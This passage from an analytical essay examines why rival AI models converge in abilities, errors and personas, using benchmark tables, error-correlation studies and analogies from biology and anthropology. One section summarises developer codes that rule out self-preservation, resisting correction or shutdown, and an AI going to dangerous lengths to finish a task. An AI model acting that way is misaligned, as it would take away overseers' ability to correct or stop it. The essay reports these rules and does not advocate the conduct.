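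That inference is less well supported than the list of inventions. Individual measurements were available for only two of the organisms, so Spiro rebuilt the other distributions from published summaries. Ordinary software also gives a similar shape when researchers deliberately alter its code, and Spiro accepts that the shape alone might show only that a system has interlocking parts. The share of improvements also depends on how Spiro gathered the data. None of the 140 experiments that Spiro collected by hand improved performance, so all the improvements come from the 795 that an AI model extracted from papers. Spiro attributes this to the hand-collected set containing only removals, but the 13% figure is also for removals, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

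If Spiro is right about the landscape, convergence is evidence that a problem has few good solutions, and it does not favor foresight over market selection. But the architecture case does count against the simple market explanation that ordinary customers selected the shared features. Attention and gating were in wide use years before ChatGPT created a mass market for AI assistants, so those customers cannot have selected them. Researchers adopted them because networks that had them did better on tests.

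Designs can also share parts and still differ as a whole. Spiro's catalogue contains 125 named architectures introduced between 2012 and 2024, and the variety was still growing at the end of that period, though more slowly.

The argument that few good solutions exist also fits some traits better than others. A network may have only a handful of efficient ways to handle a long document, but there are many good metaphors for time, and engineers have no reason to prefer a river. When a trait has many equally good alternatives, the fact that it works does not explain why models share it.

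### The character developers say they want

Several developers have published direct evidence of the persona they intend their models to have. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft followed with a draft code of conduct in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft as 37 pages centred on human control, meant to guide the company's models from 2027.

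All three companies want people to be able to correct and stop the model. The Model Spec rules out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as goals in their own right. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft requires a model never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. The last rule addresses the worry that an AI might go to dangerous lengths to finish a task.

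The companies differ more over how a model should reach its decisions. OpenAI relies on a chain of command, in which its rules outrank the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and those usually outrank the user's. Anthropic sets a few absolute limits but otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate good judgement. It wants Claude to refuse even Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical, but to do so openly and without sabotage. Models trained in these two ways could behave alike in ordinary conversations but differently in unusual ones.

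The overlap is good evidence that developers chose some traits on purpose, but much weaker evidence that they chose them independently. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released their documents for anyone to reuse, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the draft a constitution of sorts, after Anthropic had used the word "constitution" for years. The draft is also meant for models from 2027, so it cannot have caused any likeness that people noticed in 2026. Finally, these documents describe what companies aim for, and training may fail to produce the character they describe.

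### Selection among the choosers

Defenders of market selection can reply that developers do choose, but those who choose badly lose customers, so their choices are also subject to selection. If the surviving companies share good judgement, that may be because the market removed those with poor judgement.

In his plain-language account of the dispute, Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that the market eliminates unsuccessful AIs, and disagrees only about whether the winners will be selfish. One of the cases that Boudry and Friederich use to defend foresight also involves some selection. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, thanks to better physics and engineering and to regulation. But passengers also cared about safety, and companies that neglected it risked heavy losses. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, the legal settlements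 helped to bankrupt the airline.

The reply is strongest where developers made different choices and some lost business as a result. Imagine ten developers, nine of which add a feature within a year because published tests show that it helps. The tenth refuses and goes out of business. Every surviving model now has the feature, but selection removed only the tenth developer, and the other nine changed their own products. To explain those nine by selection as well, a selectionist would have to show that they owed their good judgement to an earlier round in which developers with worse judgement had failed.

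The market can also influence a choice without selecting anything, as when a developer adds a feature because it expects to lose customers otherwise.

Selection is probably also slower among companies than among models. A developer can replace a disappointing model within months, while a company with poor judgement can survive on investors' money for years. In the four years since ChatGPT came out, selection has had far fewer chances to act on companies than on the models they chose.

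## The view that shared sources made the models alike

On a third view, the developers were never independent, because they drew on the same web pages and on one another's work. The market view and the foresight view both treat each developer as a separate case, so if five companies' models acquire the same trait, that looks like five confirmations that the trait sells, or that it works. If the trait came from shared sources, the five cases may amount to only one piece of evidence.

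### Galton's problem

Anthropologists ran into this difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. Some named parents after their children, calling a man "father of Mary", for example. In some, a husband lived with his wife's family. Tylor found 22 peoples with both customs, where chance would have produced about 11. He took such overlaps as signs of causes that act on people everywhere.

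Francis Galton, who heard Tylor present the work, objected that peoples borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics* relays his point that customs with a common source are duplicate copies of one original. If Tylor's 22 cases came from only four or five originals, the excess over chance would mean very little. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

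Mace, in *On the Use of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods to Test Co-evolutionary Hypotheses*, imagines nine related cultures, four of which have changed in the same two ways. The second change may have followed the first on four separate occasions, which would be strong evidence that one makes the other more likely. Or both changes may have happened only once, in a common ancestor, which could be a coincidence. The nine cultures would look the same today in either case, so a survey of the present cannot show which happened.

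The mistake is easy to make with countries too. Countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, and *Neighbours and relatives* attributes this correlation to the concentration of both in northern Europe. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reanalysed twelve published correlations between national characteristics, controlling for how close the countries were in geography and language. Half of the correlations were then compatible with no association. In their simulations, ordinary regression on strongly clustered but unrelated variables produced a false link up to 77% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

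### Forty species, three data points

Biologists have the same problem with species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) considers a researcher who plots brain size against body size for eight species. If the eight species are four pairs of close relatives, the plot contains little more than four independent points. In his worst case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty. The plot shows a statistically significant relationship even though neither group shows one on its own, and the forty species provide only about three independent points.

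Random sampling doesn't help. Felsenstein imagines two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A researcher who picks 50 of the 200 at random still has, in effect, only two independent data points. Someone who compares hundreds of downloadable AI models could likewise overcount the independent cases if most of the models are modified versions of a few base models.

His remedy is to compare differences between relatives. The difference between two sister species arose after they split, so it excludes whatever both inherited from their common ancestor. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare only what each developer changed in two models built on the same base model.

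### How biologists check for adaptation

Independent origins are valuable evidence when researchers can establish them. In their 2026 review, *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, Allard and Kumar call convergence compelling evidence that a trait evolved because it was useful, but they count only independently acquired traits as convergent. They also warn that chance produces a great deal of genetic similarity.

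Echolocation is their clearest example. Bats and toothed whales evolved it separately, and one scan of their proteins reported signs of convergence at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers found that the same method gave similar results for bats and cows, which do not echolocate, so much of the apparent signal was background. A later method compared each echolocating species with a close relative that does not echolocate, which cancels much of the effect of shared ancestry, and genes for hearing then stood out clearly.

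The AI counterpart of the cow would be a trait that no customer pays for, such as comparing time to a river. If rival models had become similar in such traits as quickly as in coding, their similarity in coding would be weak evidence of market selection. The counterpart of the paired relatives would be models that share a base model but serve different customers.

Allard and Kumar also describe direct interventions. When researchers reduced the activity of one gene in a gliding marsupial, its gliding membrane grew out less. AI researchers can intervene more easily than biologists because they can retrain a small model without a suspected shared source.

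### Six routes

A trait can reach several developers, without market selection for that trait, in at least six ways:

- Developers train on much the same web text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, keeps an archive of billions of web pages. According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 trained on it. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which relays an investigation by The Atlantic, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that use it.
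- They buy data and judgements from outside firms. Google and OpenAI both pay such firms to grade their models' work, as Palazzolo and Weinberg, in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, report. If two companies use the same graders, and the graders like bullet points, both models may learn to write them.
- They use published methods. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, list datasets, software libraries, training algorithms and tests among the things that AI researchers routinely share.
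- Staff change employers and take their knowledge with them. Meta invested in Scale AI, a data supplier, and hired its chief executive. Many AI companies then stopped working with Scale, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, perhaps because they did not want a rival to learn what they had been buying.
- Some developers distil a rival's model, as Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of doing with Claude.
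- Developers imitate what they can see from outside, such as a popular feature or a way of laying out answers.

Only web text and published methods reach practically every developer. Suppliers link only the companies they serve, and an engineer who changes jobs links two. Distillation makes a student model more like its teacher without changing the teacher, though two students of the same teacher will also come to resemble each other. Imitation also usually links only a few companies, unless everyone copies the same leader.

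If web text is the main cause, all developers' models should be alike to roughly the same degree, whereas distillation should produce clusters of models around popular teacher models. Market selection would not easily explain a cluster whose developers sold to different customers.

A shared source explains why models are alike at one date more easily than why they become more alike. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, from 2020, came from Common Crawl, so developers shared this source long before 2026. If they drew on it equally throughout, it could explain a steady level of similarity. To explain convergence, defenders of this view need to show that sharing increased, for example through more distillation, or that models reproduced the common text more closely as they improved.

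### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues put this argument in a form that researchers can test on AI. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that deployed systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to all fail the same people.

They illustrate it with hiring. A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer's software makes the same mistake. To measure this, they divide the observed rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed people independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject half of the suitable applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would reject 12.5% of those applicants. If all three actually reject 25%, the ratio is 2.

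In one set of experiments, simple prediction models learned from credit and census records. In some groups, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from a different random draw from the same pool. The models that shared records generally made errors about the same people more often, even though overall error rates were nearly identical in the two kinds of groups.

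Sharing a base model gave less consistent results. Bommasani and colleagues built image classifiers in several ways and found that those with no common base model were the most alike in their failures, though they had expected them to be the least alike. They suspect that the base model's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from picking up the quirks of the small dataset that all the classifiers used. They conclude that sharing leads to more uniform outcomes but does not fully explain them.

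The hypothesis is still current, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites this work as support for it. But the original experiments used small classifiers and measured only failures. They make it plausible that shared data gives chatbots common blind spots, though they don't show that it also makes their manner alike.

### How many developers are there, really?

A pollster who asks two people in one household whether they own a television has learned one fact. Statisticians have a formula for such cases, which gives the number of independent cases that *n* related ones are worth:

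effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two cases. For AI models, it should be the correlation that shared causes produce, which ranges from 0 if the developers have nothing in common to 1 if they are complete copies of one another.

If models from five developers have all acquired the same trait and *r* is 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the five count as about 2.8 independent cases. If *r* is 0.8, they count as about 1.2. Finding more developers with the trait helps little, because the effective number of cases can never exceed 1/*r*, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. At *r* = 0.8, twenty developers count as only 1.23 cases.

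Researchers have applied the formula to AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes.

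Using these correlations in the argument about convergence would be circular. Kohli wanted to know how far to trust a majority vote, and for that purpose it doesn't matter why the models make the same mistakes. It matters here because the question is what made the models alike. Suppose that market selection alone had made five unconnected developers' models identical. Their similarity would give an *r* of 1, and the formula would then count five real confirmations as one. A biologist who measured kinship by body shape would make the same error, counting sharks and dolphins as nearly one case and so discarding a clear example of convergence.

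Biologists have mistaken convergence for shared ancestry. Allard and Kumar recount that early family trees built from a single protein placed the harbour seal with whales and dolphins, because the protein had converged in these diving mammals. *PhyloLM* (2024) builds family trees of AI models from their outputs. It correctly recovered the relations among five models of the Mistral family, which their creators had disclosed. But if the market had made unrelated models alike, the same method could wrongly group them as relatives.

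The estimate of *r* therefore has to come from history. Biologists weight species by shared ancestry, so each close relative counts as a fraction of a data point, according to notes from UBC's zoology department. Claessens and colleagues measured how related nations are using maps and language trees rather than the national characteristics they were trying to explain. For AI developers, the equivalent would be records of overlapping training text, common suppliers, staff moves and distillation. Companies keep most of this secret, so nobody has a good estimate, and 0.2 and 0.8 are illustrations. The right value would also vary by trait. The formula assumes that every pair of developers is about equally related, which distillation makes doubtful.

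### Why did the source spread?

A defender of market selection can accept all of this and still ask how the sources came to be shared. In Mace's example, a society can copy a neighbour's plough instead of inventing its own, but it would hardly bother if it had no use for ploughs. She therefore counts borrowing as evidence alongside invention. If a distantly related society adopts the plough and then acquires another trait common among plough users, she regards that as some of the strongest evidence of a functional link between the two.

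Developers likewise adopted relatively few of the thousands of published methods available to them. If those were the ones that had already made someone's model perform or sell better, then success determined which methods developers came to share, whether or not such copying counts as selection.

Inherited traits can also be useful. Most mammals have five digits on each limb, and Mace argues that this is probably not just inertia, because grazing animals lost digits when fewer worked better. Felsenstein grants that his warning about ancestry doesn't apply to traits that respond almost immediately to selection, though he doubts this happens often. It may be more true of AI models than of animals, since a developer can retrain a model to change its manner within months. If every model keeps a habit that would be easy to remove, customers probably don't mind it much.

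Some traits spread without helping anyone. Mace thinks such "infectious" traits are rare in human cultures. She notes that the Amish have to shield themselves from television, while other Americans exposed to Amish life show little interest in giving up their cars and zips. Her argument is less convincing for AI, because people can often adopt one custom without the rest, whereas a distilled model may acquire many of its teacher's traits at once. A developer who wants the teacher's coding skill may get its stock phrases too. Those phrases then spread because the teacher was good at coding, even if customers would prefer a model without them.

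## How far capabilities and errors have converged

All three explanations assume that rival models are alike. For abilities, that could mean that the leading models get similar scores, are good at the same things, or make the same mistakes. Each can be true without the others. Two students may both average 70%, one by doing well in history and the other by doing well in physics, and two students who both get 70% in history may have missed different questions.

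### Close scores

By late 2026 the leading developers' best models scored nearly the same on some well-known tests. The scores below are for models tested in October and November 2026 and come from *Results* by ARC Prize, a foundation whose puzzles are meant to be new to the models. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are picture puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model into games without telling it the rules or the goal.

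| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the software around it, so the similar scores in the top three rows may not mean that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have drawn level. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

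Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed the adapter to reach 100%. The near-tie at the top of the table therefore does not show how close the three models would be on the standard setup.

The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic also widened between March and July 2026, then narrowed by November. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best verified score was 0.51%, so every developer was close to zero (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). In late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The previous record was 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Developers release models at different times, so the gap on a given day depends partly on who released last, and whether the companies appear to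 be converging depends on which dates are compared.

Even the July gap depended on the setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two extra settings and reported a score of 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5. Zeng and colleagues ran both companies' models with their own software around them. On the public set of games, Claude models reached 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13% without the software, reached 95%, so the software around two models can bring their scores close together.

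Downloadable models score far below the best models on this test. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and its V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, less than GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. That puts it at least three months behind, and over that time the best score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Part of the gap probably reflects size and cost. Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored even lower.

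### How a saturated test creates false convergence

Suppose two children take the same easy spelling test every year. At six, one scores 50% and the other 80%. At twelve, they score 98% and 99%. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 1 because both children can now spell almost every word on the test, but one may still be years ahead at spelling difficult words.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark, or standard test, saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are alike but well below that level, the test has stagnated. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%.

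ARC Prize's scores show the effect at a single date. DeepSeek's model trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 4 points on ARC-AGI-1, about 18 on ARC-AGI-2 and about 94 on ARC-AGI-3. The adapter may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but the earlier GPT-6 Astra, on the standard setup, still scored about 57 points more than DeepSeek's model. A researcher who saw only the scores on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, might conclude that DeepSeek had almost caught up.

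Scores near the ceiling also make differences in reliability look smaller than they are. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra fails 4.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 fails 6.2%. Their scores are only two percentage points apart, but Fable fails about 50% more often.

Harder tests leave room for the best models to improve their scores, but they make trends difficult to follow. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, or on the mathematics test MATH-500. Indian developers' models do best on those two tests. Because the leading developers and those behind them report results on different tests, nobody can trace the gap between them on a single test from 2023 to 2026. Saturation is a likely reason for the omission, though cost or marketing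 could also explain it.

Researchers could at least exclude the worst cases of saturation before they count a narrowing gap in scores as convergence. They could use the rule in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which treats a test as saturated if the best model leads the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range.

### Similar totals, different strengths

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) is the clearest study of whether developers' models are good at the same things. It uses scores from 34 models by 10 developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026, on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on the coding test, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points.

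Across all 34 models, good coders were usually good at science too, with a correlation of 0.72. Amin fitted a line to predict the science score from the coding score:

science = 0.513 × coding + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding, from which the line predicts a science score of about 87.9. It scored 91.3, about 3.4 points above the prediction. On average, though, Anthropic's models were 6.9 points below the line, while Google's were 5.5 points above it, so the two companies' models had noticeably different balances of science and coding skill.

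These leanings are not very stable. DeepSeek went from 11.2 points above the line to 4.7 below it in four releases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.1 points below the line shortly before Opus 4.6 scored above it. GPT-5.4 moved by 7.8 points when it had more computing time to answer, which is more than either Google's or Anthropic's average leaning. Most of the scores also come from the developers, who choose their own settings. Over time, developers moved both towards the line and away from it, so the data do not show a steady convergence of strengths.

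Newer models show a similar pattern. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on a broad index of ability, only 2 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but led by about 21 points on a harder coding test. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Results were more mixed later in the year. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* has Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on a broad index, 66 to 61, but Astra ahead at operating a computer and at finding details in long documents. A broad index averages many skills, so it can make two models look alike even when they differ widely on a particular skill.

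### Why only wrong answers count

Models that answer most questions correctly will agree with one another for that reason alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. If both improve to 95%, their agreement will rise to at least 90%, but only because both are right more often.

Researchers therefore check whether two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and for 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

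When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate which factors predict more agreement in models' errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared network architecture (7.6).

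Models from different developers may have common origins that outsiders don't know about. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, but a match this close probably has a common origin.

The one-third baseline is also rather low, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. If 70% of mistaken answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two models with otherwise unrelated errors will agree 54% of the time when both are wrong. Agreement of 60% is much less striking compared with that.

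Two models that both tend to choose "B" when they are unsure will also often make the same mistake without sharing any false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and rotated the answer options. After overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern came mainly from one very small model, so letter preference probably explains little of the agreement between leading models, but rotating the options is an easy precaution.

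### Do the leading models make the same mistakes?

The models Kim and colleagues studied are old by the standards of late 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked six newer, leading models which answer in a pair was better, and counted a judgement as an error if it differed from a reference label. The judges were three of Google's Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5.

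When models judged 400 pairs of answers, the errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. The average among the three Gemini models was 0.40, so having the same developer made no detectable difference. The correlation between a leading model and a small downloadable one was only 0.07. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the average was 0.42 between companies and 0.32 among the Gemini models.

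The leading models may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. To test this, the researchers adjusted for each case's difficulty, measured by how often the small models got it wrong. The average correlation between leading models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. But cases that are hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one. When the researchers measured difficulty by the errors of the other leading models instead, the correlation fell to 0.28, and on the safety set it fell from 0.42 to 0.19.

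The second adjustment may remove too much. If all six judges wrongly favor long answers, every case where the longer answer is worse will look "difficult", and the adjustment will subtract the shared error the researchers wanted to measure. Shared difficulty explains some of the correlation, possibly more than half on the safety set, but the study therefore cannot determine how much.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. On 14 of the 400 pairs, at least five of the six leading judges disagreed with the label, while more than half of the small models' judgements agreed with it. The leading models may be making the same mistake on these pairs, or the labels may be wrong. When the researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among the small models barely changed. But wrong labels matter more for accurate judges. For a judge that agrees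 with the labels 92% of the time, a 2% rate of wrong labels could account for a quarter of its apparent errors.

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, got a very different result for two of the same companies. They had 47 people rate how closely ten AI models' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's. Claude's and Gemini's departures from the expert correlated at only 0.12, although their overall ratings were almost equal. Gemini stayed closer to the expert on reasoning questions, while Claude was far closer on questions of professional knowledge.

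In the same study, the other eight models, including ChatGPT, had an average correlation of 0.90, and adjusting for difficult questions lowered it only to 0.84. These eight had much worse ratings than Claude and Gemini. The best models were therefore the least alike, the opposite of what one would expect from Kim and colleagues' regression.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. An open question can have several good answers, so two models can differ from the expert's answer in unrelated ways without either being wrong. Aledhari and colleagues also used the companies' ordinary web products, whose hidden instructions and tools may affect the answers. The 0.12 is good evidence that Claude and Gemini can answer open questions quite differently, but weak evidence about whether they make the same factual mistakes.

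Models can also miss the same question in different ways, which a count of shared wrong answers would not show. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorted older models' mistakes by type. All the models often left out part of an answer, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to logical errors and a Mixtral model to calculation errors.

### Errors in estimates and forecasts

Numerical questions avoid the problem of tempting options but have another problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82.

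Much of that could come from the arithmetic. If one forecaster always answers 30% and another always answers 60%, both errors are exactly 1 lower when an event happens than when it does not. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 1, even though the two forecasters share no opinions. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison would be more convincing if the humans had answered the same 568 questions.

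*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 downloadable models on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many piano tuners work in a large city. Every model's estimates were pulled towards a few million, so they were too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. This bias alone would make the models' errors correlate. After the researchers removed it, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.

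This is stronger evidence of shared errors than the forecasting result, though it comes from small models. Fortuna and Bertalanič also checked the answer key and found that possible mistakes in it were not the main cause of the shared errors. Models trained on similar text would make the same errors, but so would unrelated models if the questions were misleading.

### Why accurate models might share more errors

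Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, and they suggest that newer models may therefore be converging. But they compared more accurate models with less accurate ones and did not follow developers over time, so the pattern could arise even if no two models had become more alike in how they answer any question.

Suppose an exam contains 30 ordinary questions and 10 trick questions. When two models both miss an ordinary question, they give the same wrong answer a third of the time. When both miss a trick question, they do so 90% of the time, because each trick question has one especially tempting wrong answer. Two weak models miss all 40 questions and give the same wrong answer to 19 of them, or 48%. Two strong models miss only the trick questions and give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 10, or 90%. The rate of agreement on errors is almost twice as high for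 the strong models only because they don't miss the ordinary questions.

Mistakes in the answer key also make models' errors look more alike. When the key is wrong, very good models all give the correct answer and are all marked wrong. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

The link between accuracy and shared errors is poor evidence for any one of the three explanations for likeness, because each can account for it. Accurate models may have learned from more of the same web text and so picked up the same false claims. Their developers may have adopted the same successful methods, which have the same weaknesses. Or customers may have rewarded accuracy, with shared errors as an unintended side effect.

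A better test would compare pairs of models from 2024 and 2026 that all score equally well on the same questions, and check whether the newer pairs share more of their errors. If they did, trick questions or a faulty answer key would not easily explain the increase.

### A trend for one pair of developers

The error studies all measure how similar models are, so they cannot show whether models have become more similar. The best direct measurement of a trend comes from a finance paper, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026). In it, models from seven developers scored transcripts of 1,946 calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions, rating qualities such as how positive the managers sounded and how clearly they answered.

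The seven models often disagreed. Across 13 measures, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for positive tone to 0.32 for integrity among the measures cited here. After managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs in one call, OpenAI's model rated the call's political risk at 0.75 because of that discussion, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the discussion but rated the risk at 0. Most of the measures have no correct score, so these are disagreements of judgement more than errors.

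Boustanifar and Mansouri then repeated three of the measures on 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, released by September 2026. They compared the two older models with each other and the two newer models with each other, as a study of convergence should:

| Measure | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clarity of answers | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of specific words | 0.37 | 0.61 |

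All three correlations rose, so the two companies' models became more alike on these tasks. The correlation for the share of specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, rose by far the most. Measuring that share is a counting task with a right answer, and the older models were bad at it. Some of the original seven estimated a transcript's length at a tenth of the true figure, and others at more than double. The newer models from both companies counted more accurately, coming closer to the result of a simple counting program. The models became more alike largely because they made fewer mistakes, which every explanation of convergence predicts.

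Clarity is more revealing because it has no agreed right answer. The correlation for clarity rose by only 0.05, and neither model moved closer to the standard word-list measure of evasive answers. The comparison covers one pair of developers and 250 calls, so a change that small may not hold for other developers or texts.

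## How far personas and writing have converged

Models can become alike in mathematics by making fewer mistakes, but there is no single correct way to greet a user or write a poem about autumn. Any convergence in personas or writing therefore needs a further explanation. It is also harder to measure, because two poems can share a mood without sharing any words, and researchers who measure different things have found opposite trends.

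### The traits that assistants pick

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared the personas of nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. In each trial, the researchers gave a model two traits from a list of 144, such as "poetic" and "methodical", and told it to adopt one of them without saying which. A separate judge model read the reply and decided which trait it showed. After 10,256 trials per model, the researchers ranked the traits using the Elo system used in chess, in which a trait gains points by beating other traits.

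Krishna and colleagues used a base model, GLM-4.5 Air, as the judge because they reasoned that the persona of a model trained as an assistant might affect its verdicts. They accept that a base model can be biased too. One judge scored all nine models, so if it tended to label ambiguous replies "structured", the nine rankings would look more alike than they are.

The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.763, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The least similar pair was Qwen 3 and Trinity Mini, at 0.636, and the most similar was GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.906. All nine models preferred businesslike traits such as "systematic" and "precise" to creative ones such as "playful". Grok, Qwen and Mistral's model came closest to treating the two groups equally, and GPT-5.1 had the lowest score for creative traits.

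The models agreed most about the traits they favoured most and least. Six of the nine ranked "structured" first, and none ranked it below ninth. Every model put "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its bottom 15. In the middle of the list, a trait's rank typically varied by about 23 places from model to model, compared with 9 places at the top and 16 at the bottom. The rank of "poetic" varied by 37 places. Krishna and colleagues conclude that each model's own personality comes from these middling traits.

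Some of that pattern comes from averaging the ranks, whatever the models are like. A trait can average close to first place only if nearly every model ranks it high. If half the models rank a trait high and half rank it low, its average falls in the middle, so traits that models rank very differently tend to end up there.

The correlations do not have this problem, but they lack a baseline. Most clients want an adviser who is precise and not foolish, so nine human consultants might also produce quite similar rankings.

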